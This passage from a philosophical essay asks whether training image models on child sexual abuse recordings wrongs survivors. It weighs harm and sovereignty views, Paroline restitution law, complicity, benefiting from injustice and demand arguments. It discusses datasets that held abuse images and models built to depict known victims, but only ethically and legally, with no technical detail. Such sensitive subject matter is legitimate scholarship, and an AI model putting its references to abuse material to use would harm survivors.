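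Suppose strangers had traded Amy's pictures for several years before she turned 17. If only felt effects count, we have to say, oddly, that they did her no harm in those years and would never have harmed her if she had not found out. They did expose her to the risk of finding out, but if that were the only harm, a trader who kept the secret better would have done less to her, which seems wrong.

Even if a person can be harmed without feeling it, we still have to say which interest the training sets back. A survivor has a strong interest in there being as few copies of the recording as possible, and a developer who downloads it adds one. But if the developer deletes that copy after training, the setback is small and brief. She may also have an interest in what people use the recording for, which training would set back however soon the developer deletes the file. That interest seems closer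 to a claim to decide how the recording is used than to a part of her wellbeing.

A survivor who does learn about the training plainly suffers a setback if the news causes her shock and renewed fear. To count as harm, the setback must also be wrongful, and she might get the news from Thiel's study or a lawyer's letter, neither of which wrongs her. So to hold the developer responsible for *harming* her, we need a reason to think the training was wrongful. It might be wrongful because the developer risked causing this distress for no good purpose. But that reason would give a survivor who never learns of the training very little to complain about, since the risk to her came to nothing.

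### The unnoticed nap

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks that cases like this count against the harm principle. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines someone who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He damages nothing and you never find out. He has not set back your interests in any ordinary sense, but he has wronged you, because it was up to you who slept there. Ripstein proposes replacing the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", which protects each person's independence from other people's choices.

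Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, examines a later version of this view, in which Ripstein writes of authority instead of sovereignty. On this view, you have authority over your person and property, so you can permit or forbid what others do with them. Your decision binds them "simply because of your say-so", and you need not show that the forbidden act would do damage.

If a survivor has authority over how recordings of her abuse are used, a developer wrongs her as soon as its training program uses one. This is so even if she never finds out. If she does, her distress makes matters worse.

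That authority may not extend so far. A photograph of you is not part of your body, and it usually isn't your property. If anyone owned an abuse photograph, it would presumably be the abuser who took it. A defender of Ripstein's view therefore has to say that control over sexual images of your body is part of your authority over your person. Benn's example of the couple filmed by a hidden camera supports this, since the person who filmed them wronged them without touching them or anything they owned. The claim would be much less plausible for a photo of a crowd that happens to include you.

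Gardner raises a different difficulty, which is that this kind of authority needs a justification. He suggests that property rights may be justified because people use things better under such a system than under the alternatives. Owners then get the final say even when they are being unreasonable, but only because the system as a whole serves people well. It is easy to argue similarly that survivors should have the final say over recordings of their abuse, since they have a great deal at stake and developers lose almost nothing by using other pictures. But this defence bases the survivor's authority on people's interests, so Ripstein's view and Feinberg's are closer than they first appear.

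Tadros (2011) objects that the sovereignty principle poorly protects people who lack the capacity for sovereignty. A three-year-old has few settled purposes to override, but is surely among those the law should protect most. Tadros concludes that a sound principle of criminal law has to draw on both harm and interference with sovereignty. The objection matters less for survivors who are now adults and can say what they want done with the recordings than for those who are still young children or who died before they could decide anything.

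### If nobody looks

A developer might reply that training is not voyeurism, because the program only does arithmetic on the picture, nobody looks at it or enjoys it, and the developer may not even know it is there.

American courts and lawmakers have put much of their emphasis on viewing. Millett (2019), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, says that every perpetrator's viewing of a child's image "inflicts distinct harm on that child". The New York Times quotes an earlier finding by Congress that each viewing is "a renewed violation of the privacy of the victims". If the harm consists in someone viewing the image, a program trained on it does not cause that harm, because the program cannot view anything.

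The objection works against the charge of humiliation, which needs an audience, but not against the charge that the developer violated the child's privacy. If a clinic sold its patients' files to a company that analysed them with software, the patients would have a complaint even if no employee ever opened a file, because the clinic would have taken away their control over who used the files and for what.

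Still, not every automatic copy seems to wrong the person shown. Backup software copies whatever is on a disk, whether it is a picture or a spreadsheet. Training, by contrast, depends on what the picture shows. It adjusts the model to be slightly better at predicting similar pictures, so the developer gains something, however little, from what the abuser recorded. It is therefore reasonable to call training, unlike backup, a use of the recording.

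A developer also cannot guarantee that nobody will look at the images. A downloaded dataset contains ordinary image files that employees may open while checking the data or that someone may steal.

### What research on survivors shows

Research on survivors mostly concerns the circulation of abuse images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite work that links the spread of CSAM to symptoms of post-traumatic stress, shame, anxiety and self-blame. They think these effects are almost certain to persist when people use AI to multiply or alter existing recordings. They also hypothesize that newly generated scenes could distort survivors' memories of what happened to them, but they say it is not yet clear whether AI-generated CSAM causes a distinct pattern of trauma.

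In a survey by Thorn, 84 per cent of teenagers and young adults agreed that deepfake nudes harm the people shown. The survey measured young people's beliefs about generated pictures. It did not measure the effects on victims or cover the use of images for training.

The evidence about training is much thinner. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the links to CSAM in training datasets as evidence of "harm and revictimization", but they cite Thiel's discovery of the links and no study of survivors' reactions. Their description is a reasonable moral judgement, but it does not show that the training causes survivors to suffer. Megan and the survivors in the Canadian survey mainly feared being seen or recognised. Training adds to such fears only if survivors know about it, or if the model later produces their likeness.

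Researchers would also find it hard to measure the effect. Amy's records are unusually informative because they cover the periods before and after she learned about the trade in her pictures, but she had begun to struggle before then. Kennedy mentions the difficulty of separating losses caused by the original abuse from those caused by circulation, but doesn't resolve it. The effect of training would be even harder to isolate. A researcher would have to find survivors who already knew that developers had used their pictures, or tell survivors who didn't know, which might itself hurt them.

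### How courts divide a loss among thousands

Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 abuse images, two of which showed Amy. She asked the court to make him pay nearly $3.4 million, mostly for lost income and the rest for treatment. Both sides agreed that she did not know who he was and that none of her losses came from knowing anything specific about him.

The trial judge awarded her nothing, because the government could not identify any loss she would have avoided if Paroline had not had the pictures. Thousands of other people would still have had them. The appeals court instead held that every possessor was liable for her entire loss from the trade in the pictures.

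Kennedy rejected both answers. He used a textbook example in which three people lean on a car and it rolls off a cliff, although any two would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without him, but excusing all three would be absurd. Paroline likewise contributed to Amy's loss even though no particular part of it depended on him. But thousands of people had contributed independently, and making one of them pay for everything would be grossly disproportionate. Kennedy therefore told courts to set a sum that reflects each defendant's "relative role in the causal process". They may consider how many other offenders there are, how many pictures the defendant had, and whether he passed them on or helped to make them. The sum should not be token, partly so that offenders do not conclude that possession is "a victimless crime".

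In his dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that Amy deserved compensation but argued that the statute gave courts no way to calculate it (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014). Courts had ordered defendants to pay her between $50 and $530,000, usually $5,000 or less. Her uncle had to pay $6,325. A court that took Kennedy's test literally and counted everyone who had viewed the pictures would arrive at a tiny sum. The table shows how much the method matters for someone in Paroline's position.

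| Method | One possessor owes |
|---|---|
| Only losses that would not have occurred without him | $0 |
| A 1/71,000 share, the estimate Roberts cites | $47 |
| The minimum Congress set in 2018 | $3,000 |
| Her whole loss from the trade | about $3.4 million |

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Sainz* (2016) shows how a court can apply the test. Jonathon Sainz had six images of a woman known as Cindy, whose losses were just over $1.1 million. He was the 136th offender ordered to pay her, so the trial judge divided the total by 136 and ordered him to pay $8,387.43.

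The appeals court upheld the sum as reasonable but conceded that what an offender owes under this method depends heavily on the order in which courts sentence people. On a loss of $1.1 million, the third offender would owe roughly $366,000 and the 3,000th about $366, even if they had done the same thing. If judges had used the formula for all 136 offenders, with the same loss figure each time, their orders would have totaled about five and a half times what Cindy lost.

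In 2018, Congress kept Kennedy's test but set a minimum of $3,000 for each person convicted of trafficking in CSAM, a category that includes possession. Payments stop once the victim has recovered her full losses. At the minimum rate, 1,134 offenders would have to pay to cover the $3.4 million Amy asked for. A victim who doesn't want to pursue offenders one by one can instead take a single payment from a public fund, initially $35,000 and rising with inflation.

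### One picture among billions

The courts asked what share of a victim's loss one offender had caused, so the relevant number was how many other people had contributed to that loss. Nobody suggested that Paroline should pay less if he also owned a million unrelated pictures. A developer who holds one of Amy's pictures is likewise one more holder of it, even though the developer might say that one abuse picture among five billion makes a negligible contribution, which may be true of its contribution to the model.

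The developer also cannot excuse itself by pointing out that thousands of other people already had the picture, since that excuse did not work for Paroline. But Amy, the victim in his case, knew that many people like him were looking at her pictures, even though she did not know about Paroline himself. This knowledge caused the losses she claimed, so the case does not show that someone can suffer a loss without knowing anything about it. The developer is in a position more like Paroline's if a survivor has read about LAION-5B and fears that her pictures were in it. If she has never heard of training data, the developer has added little or nothing to the kind of losses Amy claimed, and her complaint has to rest on something like Ripstein's argument, which does not assign the wrong a monetary value.

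Another difference is that Paroline admitted he had *knowingly* possessed abuse images, whereas a developer may not have known they were in the dataset. *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), an American case in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, suggests that this need not settle whether the developer wronged anyone. A man entered someone else's land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own, but did not cut even a bush. The court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the damage affects only how much the trespasser must pay. However, the court was ruling on the lack of damage, not on whether he had made an honest mistake.

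Philosophers disagree about whether an honest mistake can violate someone's rights. An essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) argues that a person who damages your property by accident may owe you compensation without having violated your rights. It contrasts this with the view of Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka that even a harmless and unavoidable act, such as accidentally sending a small bit of stone a hundred yards, can violate them. If they are right, a developer who trains on a child's image by mistake can violate the child's rights without being at fault. If the essay is right, the developer may owe compensation but has violated no one's rights.

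The disagreement matters most for a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still trained on a picture that no analyst had yet identified. That developer is hard to blame, though it should delete the picture once it finds out. A developer that could have checked its data against lists of known images but did not has a much weaker excuse.

The size of the dataset further weakens that excuse. At the rates Thiel found in LAION-5B, a billion web pictures would include between 170 and 560 abuse images. A developer who collects a billion pictures may not know which ones show abuse or who is in them, but can be almost certain that some do. In 2022 a developer could perhaps say that nobody had established this. After Thiel's study appeared, anyone who kept training on an unfiltered copy of LAION-5B could no longer plead ignorance.

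## Whether an output inherits the wrong done in training

Suppose two developers train identical models on a recording of a child's abuse. One deletes the model without using it. The other releases it, and a stranger uses it to make a sexual image of a child who looks like nobody in the training data. The survivor has the same complaint about the training against both developers, because both used the recording. According to the inheritance claim, she also has a complaint about the stranger's image, because the wrong done in training the model extends to the image it produced.

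There are at least four arguments for this, and each combines a claim about the facts with a moral principle.

| Version | Factual premise | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Without the abuse images, the picture would not exist or would be different | A picture that depends on a wrong carries that wrong |
| Complicity | The user knowingly joins in the wrong of training on abuse images | People who knowingly join in a wrong share responsibility for it |
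| Benefit | The user gains something from the use of abuse images | People who gain from a wrong owe something to its victims |
| Demand | Using such models leads people to seek new abuse images to train on, and so leads to more abuse | It is wrong to help create a market for abuse |

The causal version is about the picture itself, while the others are about the person who makes it. Under those, one user could be at fault and another excused for making exactly the same picture.

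### Whether the picture depends on the abuse images

Jankowicz makes the causal argument that, even if a generated image shows no actual child, "an actual child *was* harmed to create the content that trained the model", and so actual children were "necessarily" used in generating it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues similarly list training on CSAM as one way that producing an AI-generated image can revictimise real children.

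Generated images do not necessarily depend on photographs of real abuse, since a model can be trained without any. But developers very probably trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on such photographs, so it is fair to ask whether the images those models generate depend on them.

Generated images may not depend much on the abuse images in the training data. A base model that can combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography might have made nearly the same picture without any abuse images. If so, it is false that the picture would not exist without them. A critic can still make the weaker claim that the picture would have been slightly different. That is almost certainly true, but it is equally true of nearly every other photograph in the dataset, including photographs of unrelated subjects.

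But a developer who could have done without the abuse images may still have used them. If you bake a cake with stolen eggs, you have used stolen eggs even if you had your own in the fridge. Showing that the images were redundant therefore doesn't establish premise 3 of the original argument, which was that nobody used a child in making the picture.

The bigger problem for the causal version is its moral premise, because many things depend on a wrong without inheriting it. A survivor's memoir would not exist without the abuse, and neither would the abuser's conviction. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt discusses a puzzle raised by the philosopher Janna Thompson about people who owe their existence to a past injustice, for instance because a war brought their grandparents together. Such people may regret how they came to exist, but they don't wrong the victims of the war by being alive.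 A critic therefore has to say what kind of dependence passes the wrong on.

### Contributions too small to notice

Arguably, the abuse images matter however little each contributed. The best-known argument about tiny contributions is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. Once all thousand have pressed, the victims are in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that no victim noticed what he did, yet all of them obviously acted wrongly. Parfit considered two explanations. A person may be worse off without feeling the difference, or an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

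The second explanation helps when a model is trained on recordings of several victims. Its maker might tell each victim that her recordings made no real difference, but the recordings together made nearly all the difference. If we judge them as a set, adding more victims doesn't weaken anyone's complaint.

In a base model, judging the abuse images as a set may not help, because even together they may have changed very little. Parfit's case is also different, because each of his torturers contributes to somebody's pain, while each abuse image contributes to a picture, and whether that picture wrongs anyone is in dispute. His argument would support the inheritance claim only if we already knew that the picture harmed somebody.

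### Joining in a wrong that is already over

On the usual account of complicity, a user who generates a picture acts too late to be complicit in the abuse or the training. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. They suggest that a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past may not be complicit in it, because the pardon cannot have contributed to it. Similarly, by the time a user types a prompt, the abuser has made the recording and the developer has finished training on it, so the user cannot contribute to either.

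*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew what was happening. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is the size of the accomplice's contribution, and S is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. For someone who uses a finished model, C is zero, so the first term is also zero, however bad the abuse was. The second term can still be positive if the user is glad that someone trained the model on abuse images. But the same summary classes people who contributed nothing as not complicit, so any blame for sharing the purpose must be for something other than complicity, such as a vicious attitude.

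The user may well contribute to the wrong if it is ongoing. According to Jankowicz, the lawsuit against xAI alleges that the company trains Grok by default on public posts and on Grok's own outputs. If that is true, a person who generates and posts an image of the plaintiff may be supplying training material for more images of her. Someone who pays for a service whose developer knowingly keeps training on abuse images also contributes, in a small way, to what the developer does next.

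The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a wrong even if their own contribution made no difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which some 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind, but Kutz thinks each is accountable for the destruction. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains his principle that people share responsibility for a wrong others commit if they intentionally take part in it. Critics reply that Kutz abandons causation too quickly, since every airman affected at least how and when the city burned.

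Even Kutz's principle does not apply to most users of a base model. People participate in his sense only if each intends to do their part in something they are doing together, and the user and the developer have no such shared project. The developer may not have known about the abuse images, and a user who has read about them does not take part in the training by knowing about them.

The people who ask for, train, share and use a model of Olivia share the project of continuing to produce sexual images of her. On Kutz's view, each of them is accountable for that production, including someone who downloads the model late and changes nothing. But they cannot join the original abuse, which ended when police rescued her in 2013.

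### Profiting from the recordings

Butt argues that we can owe something to the victims of a wrong we merely profited from, even if we did not ask for the profit. He takes an example from Robert Fullinwider. Your neighbour pays builders to resurface his driveway, but an enemy of his secretly changes the instructions, and the builders resurface yours while you are on holiday. Fullinwider says that paying your neighbour would be generous but that you don't owe him anything. Butt thinks that if the work cost £500 and is worth £200 to you, and the enemy won't pay, you should give your neighbour up to £200. Paying more would leave you worse off than if the enemy had done nothing, which would make you a victim as well. Butt's reason for thinking you owe anything is that people who condemn a wrong but keep what they gained from it don't take their own condemnation seriously.

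Someone who generates an image chose to use the model, and so has a weaker excuse than the owner of the driveway. But it is hard to say what the user gained from the abuse images. Butt's method compares the picture with what the user would have had if the developer had left those images out of the training data. If a base model would have produced much the same picture, the user gained almost nothing, so redundancy counts against the benefit version too.

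It is also unclear whether the user gains from what caused the survivor's losses. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* points out that this kind of principle gives weight to the victim and the beneficiary having been affected by the same wrongful act or policy. Survivors lose most from the abuse and from strangers trading the recordings, whereas the user gains from the training, which may have added little to those losses. A critic can trace both the losses and the gain back to when the abuser made the recording, but then has to count everyone else who has indirectly gained from it.

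Even where the benefit version works, it leads to the wrong kind of conclusion, one that no critic of these images would accept. Butt's beneficiary is innocent so long as he pays what he owes. By the same reasoning, a man could generate as many sexual images of children as he liked, provided he paid survivors what the images were worth to him.

The argument does fit companies. Butt notes that a driveway's worth to somebody is hard to measure, but money benefits anyone who receives it. A company that sells access to a model trained on recordings of abuse has a measurable income and could pay some of it to the people in the recordings. *Is It Wrong to Benefit from Injustice?* distinguishes three possible grounds for such a duty: that we should oppose injustice, give up benefits causally linked to wrongdoing, or not sustain a wrongful harm. The third suits a seller of victim models especially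 well, since each sale prolongs what the maker did to the victim.

### The landscape made by the same model

Suppose someone uses an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate a picture of a mountain lake. The same weights produce the lake and a sexual image, so every abuse image that changed those weights in training changed them for both. If outputs inherit the wrong done in training, the lake picture inherits it too. But a person who prints the lake picture does not seem to wrong an abused child. So it seems that outputs don't inherit the wrong done in training, and that anything wrong with the sexual image must have another explanation.

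This is a serious objection to the causal version, and comparing a model to a cake strengthens it, because every slice contains stolen egg. The benefit version has a similar difficulty, since the person with the lake has also gained from the model. Butt concedes that a wrong can have very many beneficiaries, and mentions what the philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls the "contagion of injustice". *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* argues that writers on the subject have neglected cases in which it is implausible that the beneficiary has any duty to the victims.

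Inherited wrong would also extend beyond abuse images. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) lists six large collections of pictures that include people and reports that none of the images in any of them were obtained with consent. One of the six, Tiny Images, was the source of CIFAR-10, which Carlini and colleagues used in their research on memorised pictures. If every wrong in a dataset passes to whatever people make with it, then research on protecting people's privacy inherits a wrong too.

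Some people accept that even harmless-looking outputs inherit the wrong done in training. Prabhu and Birhane compare models trained on such collections to blood diamonds. They choose computer-generated art as their example because it looks so harmless, and say that it still bears a "downstream burden". Thorn's reasoning that training on CSAM alters everything a model makes suggests the same conclusion.

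That position is consistent, but it gives little support for condemning the sexual image in particular. The wrong the lake image inherits must be slight, or else many people have gravely wronged abused children by generating pictures for greetings cards. If the sexual image inherits only the same wrong, that wrong cannot be why we think the sexual image is so much worse than the lake image.

The comparison with conflict diamonds is also misleading. People objected to them mainly because the sales paid for wars that were still being fought. That argument is about demand, so it does not apply to a ring that has been in a drawer since 1900.

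Copyright lawyers have also had to separate wrongs in a model's training from wrongs in its outputs. *Training on Trial* (2026) describes how two American judges disagreed about AI companies that trained on pirated works. Judge William Alsup held that the company's use of them was infringing, whereas Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat their unlawful origin as decisive. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that the law must assess a model's outputs use by use, and that an output may infringe if it is substantially similar to a protected work. On that approach, even if a company stole a novel to train its model, the stories the model writes would not necessarily all infringe.

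### Exempting the landscape

A critic could say that the wrong passes only to outputs that resemble the abuse imagery, which would exempt a generated picture of a lake. Benn gives some reason to think that resemblance matters when combined with a causal connection. Benn borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him. But when a picture does derive from a photograph of us, Benn thinks our claim over it grows stronger the more it looks like us.

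Benn means resemblance to a particular person, just as copyright law concerns similarity to a particular work. A wholly generated image resembles abuse recordings only in a general way, as one picture of a lighthouse resembles another. If the critic requires resemblance to a particular survivor, then the picture shows a real child, premise 2 is false, and the inheritance claim is unnecessary. If a general resemblance is enough, the critic still has to explain why it is enough.

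Another suggestion is that the wrong passes only to outputs that draw on an ability the abuse images helped to create. This is more promising because it could in principle be tested by retraining the model without those images and seeing what it can no longer do. The retrained model would presumably draw lakes just as well. A model fine-tuned on recordings of abuse would lose most of the ability its maker wanted. Nobody knows how much of that ability a base model would lose.

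Jankowicz points out that Steven Anderegg, the defendant in the Seventh Circuit case, allegedly made his images with Stable Diffusion, and that researchers had found suspected CSAM in a dataset used to train it. But the court's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), records an allegation that he added software components that extended what the program could depict. If so, those components may have shaped the images at least as much as the base model did, and searching LAION-5B cannot show how they were made.

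A third reply is that the wrong passes on only when the output injures the person in the recording again. This clearly happens if people can recognise her. The injury is less obvious if nobody can, but two of Benn's cases help. In one, a racist terrorist group adopts as its symbol a swirled handprint you left in wet paint on a fence. In the other, your photographs of tidy playrooms turn up as backgrounds in sexual images of children. You might be horrified in either case, though no one could identify you. Benn doesn't decide whether anyone would need your consent, but your objection would be to the purpose your handprint was used for, rather than to its being used at all.

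This points to a better reply than any of the three, which is that an output inherits a wrong when it serves the purpose for which someone committed that wrong. Butt thinks that a beneficiary's duty is clearest where the wrongdoer meant that person to benefit, because if the beneficiary does nothing, the wrongdoer gets what he wanted. People who record and trade abuse images generally do so for sexual use. Someone who gets sexual images of children from a model trained on those recordings is putting the recordings to the same use. This reply exempts a picture of a lake made with the same model, and it explains why a general resemblance to abuse images could matter.

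The reply still requires a causal contribution, however, because a recording is only used in a picture if it helped produce that picture. The strength of the reply therefore still depends on what the abuse images added to the model.

### Nazi experiments and the Pernkopf atlas

Doctors have argued for decades over a similar question, whether to use knowledge obtained by terrible means. In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp immersed prisoners in icy water to learn how to revive airmen who had come down at sea. Dozens of the prisoners died. In the 1980s the American physiologist Robert Pozos wanted to use the results in his hypothermia research. Supporters said that the results might save lives and that ignoring them would not help the dead. Opponents answered that citing the experiments would present murder as legitimate science. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger argued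 in the New England Journal of Medicine that the Dachau doctors had done the experiments so badly that the results were unreliable.

The dispute over Eduard Pernkopf's anatomy atlas is harder, because nobody doubts its quality. Pernkopf was a committed Nazi who ran the University of Vienna's medical faculty. A university inquiry in the 1990s found that his institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people, and some of the paintings in the atlas probably show them. Some surgeons still consult the atlas because it depicts small nerves so well. In 2017 Rabbi Joseph Polak wrote guidance, known as the Vienna Protocol, which allows surgeons to use it to help a patient if they disclose its origins.

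The comparison helps with the lake image. On this view, a surgeon who opens the atlas doesn't wrong the people in it a second time, but should not be indifferent to them either. Likewise, it seems reasonable to ask people who know how the early Stable Diffusion models were made to prefer a model trained without abuse imagery if one will do. That would be a modest kind of inheritance, which calls for care about where a tool comes from without making every use of it wrong.

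The comparison fails for a sexual image. The case for using the atlas is that a patient might otherwise lose the use of a hand, and no one gains anything comparable from a sexual image of a child. The surgeon's aim is also unrelated to those of the people who carried out the executions, whereas the user of the image wants much the same thing as the person who traded the recording. Polak's condition would make no sense either, because telling a patient about the dead can honour them, but attaching a notice about abused children to a sexual image would not honour anyone.

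Many survivors are also alive and could be asked what they think, while surgeons have to guess what the people in the atlas would have said. But a surgeon can use a different book, whereas someone who uses a base model cannot set aside the abuse images and keep the rest.

People who defend using the atlas say that nothing else is as good, but a developer can't say that about abuse images in a general dataset, because the model would probably have been nearly as capable without them. The causal version is weaker if the images contributed less, but the developer also had less excuse for using them.

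### Whether generated images create demand for new abuse

The demand version concerns children who may be abused in future, so it doesn't depend on an image inheriting a past wrong. It is also the version that Parfit's argument supports. If ten thousand requests for generated images led on average to one new recording of abuse, no one could show that any single user had caused it, but the users together would have. As with the torturers, the small size of each contribution would not excuse it.

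The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to real recordings in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), accepting that a state could reasonably expect a ban on possessing them to reduce demand and therefore production. In the Anderegg case, Judge Lee suggested in a separate opinion, quoted by The Federalist (2026), that the market for generated images may affect "the demand for actual CSAM on which the AI models can train".

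Demand for generated images would lead to new abuse only if it encouraged people to train more models, those people wanted new recordings rather than old ones, and abusers responded by recording abuse that they would not otherwise have committed.

There is some evidence for the first. At least one forum visitor looked for a model of Olivia, and websites that sell access to models of children have a reason to add more.

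The second is more doubtful. Unlike someone who buys a recording for its own sake, someone who trains a model can reuse the same recordings, and others can copy the model without limit. Old recordings are plentiful, and models of child actors need no recordings of abuse at all.

Lee's evidence was that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. This shows that developers have trained on such material, but LAION's software gathered the links to those images from the public web. Nobody asked an abuser to supply them, so the discovery is not evidence about demand.

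Better evidence would be messages in which people ask or pay for new recordings to train on, or a prosecution of someone who had abused a child for that purpose. Even then, the defendant might have abused the child anyway. Researchers could also compare the number of newly identified victims before and after models became common in different places, but the comparison would be hard to trust if it relied on hotline figures, which are a poor guide to trends.

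The evidence from the forum concerns models of known victims and does not show whether anyone has committed new abuse to train a model. Models could also reduce demand for real images. The Supreme Court speculated in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that convincing virtual images would drive real ones off the market, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if a substitute would do. This is no better supported than the worry that models increase demand, which is reasonable but which nobody has so far established.

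It is weakest for a person who runs a downloaded model at home and tells no one. Nobody receives money or learns that there is another user, except perhaps through one more download on a counter.

*No Face No Case* (2025) reports a broader claim by state attorneys general that generated images support the market for exploitation by making the sexualisation of children seem normal. If so, the same is true of realistic drawings and of images from models trained without abuse imagery. This may be a good reason to object to all of them, but the objection doesn't depend on any wrong done in training.

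### Victim models and base models

The causal version is strongest for a model of one known victim, such as Olivia. The model could not produce her likeness without pictures of her, and a maker who trained it on recordings of her abuse has used them again for the purpose for which people traded them. People who request or share the model take part in a continuing wrong, and those who sell it owe her at least their profits. A man who finds the model file and uses it alone may not be complicit in the training, but he still wrongs her directly by making a sexual image of her. That would be true even if the maker had trained the model on her school photographs.

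The inheritance claim matters more when a model fine-tuned on recordings of several victims produces a child who looks like none of them. The picture doesn't show any of the survivors, but the model's ability to make it came from the recordings as a group, and it serves the same purpose as they did. The causal version is therefore persuasive here, provided we accept that a survivor's authority covers what people make from the recordings as well as the recordings themselves. A defender could reply that her authority ends once nothing of her remains visible. But then a maker could turn recordings of her abuse into an endless supply of sexual images and wrong her only once, during training, which is hard to believe. How much we should blame a user depends partly on what they knew about the model.

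For a base model, all four versions are weak. The picture would probably have been much the same without the abuse images. The user had no part in the training and shares no project with the developer, unless the service is still training its models on such material. There may be almost no benefit to give up, and the effect on demand is unproven. The survivors' strongest complaint is against the developer who used the recordings. This assessment could change if an experiment showed that removing the abuse images greatly reduced a base model's ability to produce AI-generated CSAM, or if a particular output was found to depend heavily on one recording that appeared many times in the data.

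## Test cases: clean models, second-generation models and detectors

If recordings of a survivor's abuse were used to train a model, the survivor has a complaint against its developer. Most people who object to generated images would also object to a sexual image of a child from a model trained on no abuse images, and the survivor's complaint cannot explain what is wrong with that image.

### The same picture from a clean model

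A model trained on abuse imagery and a clean model could in principle produce the same wholly generated image, though a clean model may be hard to make in practice. Someone who knows where each copy came from and still finds them equally wrong must be objecting to something other than the training data.

A picture's history can matter. Even if a photograph of a child's abuse matched a generated image pixel for pixel, nobody would think the two equally bad, because a child suffered for the photograph. The comparison with the clean model shows only that at least part of the objection has a source other than the picture's history. It may also hide a real difference. If something else makes both models' pictures very bad, we might hardly notice a further wrong done to survivors in training.

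Benn lists three arguments that could apply to the clean picture: pornography corrupts its viewers, encourages them to harm others, and harms women as a group. Under the first argument, the only victim is the viewer, who chose to look. The victims under the second would be children nobody can yet identify, and the evidence that such pictures encourage abuse is poor.

The argument about women comes from the philosopher Neil Levy. In *Virtual child pornography* (2002), he found the evidence that computer-made images harm children inconclusive at best, but denied that the images were therefore harmless. Patridge (2013), in *Pornography, Ethics, and Video Games*, explains his reasoning that such images present the unequal relationship between an adult and a child as sexually exciting. In a sexist society, the argument goes, people keep women unequal partly by treating them as sexually unequal.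 Any image that makes inequality exciting therefore contributes to the oppression of women by supporting the assumption that inequality is as it should be.

This argument doesn't depend on how the picture was made, so it applies equally to both models. If Levy is right, even the clean picture harms women in general. But a picture that never leaves one man's computer presumably adds almost nothing to what a whole society assumes. Patridge also observes that advertisements sexualise inequality, and may do more damage because they are everywhere and people accept them. A law aimed at this harm would have reason to start with advertising.

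Patridge accepts that Levy may be right about women but thinks this is the wrong kind of reason to object to the picture, because it doesn't explain why it matters that the picture shows a child. If women were fully equal, Levy's objection would no longer apply, but the picture would hardly become acceptable. Patridge also doesn't think the same argument can simply be made about children. Sexualised images help to oppress women because the culture tolerates so many of them, whereas it has very little tolerance for sexualised images of children.

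Patridge's own suggestion does not depend on harm. If you are watching television alone and a comedian you know to be racist tells a joke meant to demean black people, you seem to have a moral reason not to be amused, even if your laughter would hurt nobody. Patridge then imagines a video game in which players assault a character because it is a child. Real abusers choose their victims for the same reason, so it is reasonable to see the game as a reflection of real abuse and to refuse to enjoy it. Patridge admits that the argument shows only that this response is reasonable, not that everyone ought to share it.

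This argument comes closer than Levy's to explaining why the clean picture disturbs us. But it is an objection to the viewer's enjoyment, and it doesn't identify anyone the viewer wrongs. A follower of Mill could accept it and still say that the picture has no victim, while a legal moralist could cite it as a reason to condemn the picture anyway. The objection from training data does identify particular victims, but it doesn't apply to a clean model's picture, and the objections that do apply identify none.

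### A model trained on another model's pictures

Someone could also train a second-generation model entirely on pictures made by an abuse-trained model. No photograph of anyone would be in the new model's training data, and its developer could truthfully advertise it as trained only on synthetic images.

The influence of the abuse images need not fade with each generation of models. In the lighthouse example, fine-tuning on ten photographs of a red tower raised the share of a tower that the model painted red from 20 to 92.7 per cent. If someone trains a copy from scratch on that model's pictures alone, its weight settles at their average, which is also 92.7 per cent. If each later copy is trained the same way on the pictures of the one before, even the hundredth has the same figure.

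The influence falls only when other data dilutes it. If someone instead starts from a base model whose old value of 20 counts as one photograph, fine-tuning it on ten of those generated pictures brings the value to 86.1, and using a thousand brings it back to almost 92.7. Real models copy each other less perfectly, so some detail will be lost. But we can learn little from the number of generations unless we also know what other data went into each one.

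Which pictures the developer copies matters more. If the original model draws a known victim such as Olivia, a copy trained on those pictures will learn her face, and its images will show a real person no matter how many models come in between. If the developer copies only pictures of mountain lakes, the copy may learn nothing about children or sex, and it inherits little of what the abuse images contributed to the original.

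The difficult case is a second-generation model trained on generated sexual images of children who resemble no real person. Benn argues that altering a photograph does not remove the need for consent from the person in it, but accepts that enough changes can break the connection. If the original model owed its ability to recordings of several victims, the second model does too, even after two rounds of training. Perhaps nothing of any one recording remains in the second model, but that was already true of the original. Anyone who thinks the original's images wrong the survivors therefore has no reason to think differently about the second model's images.

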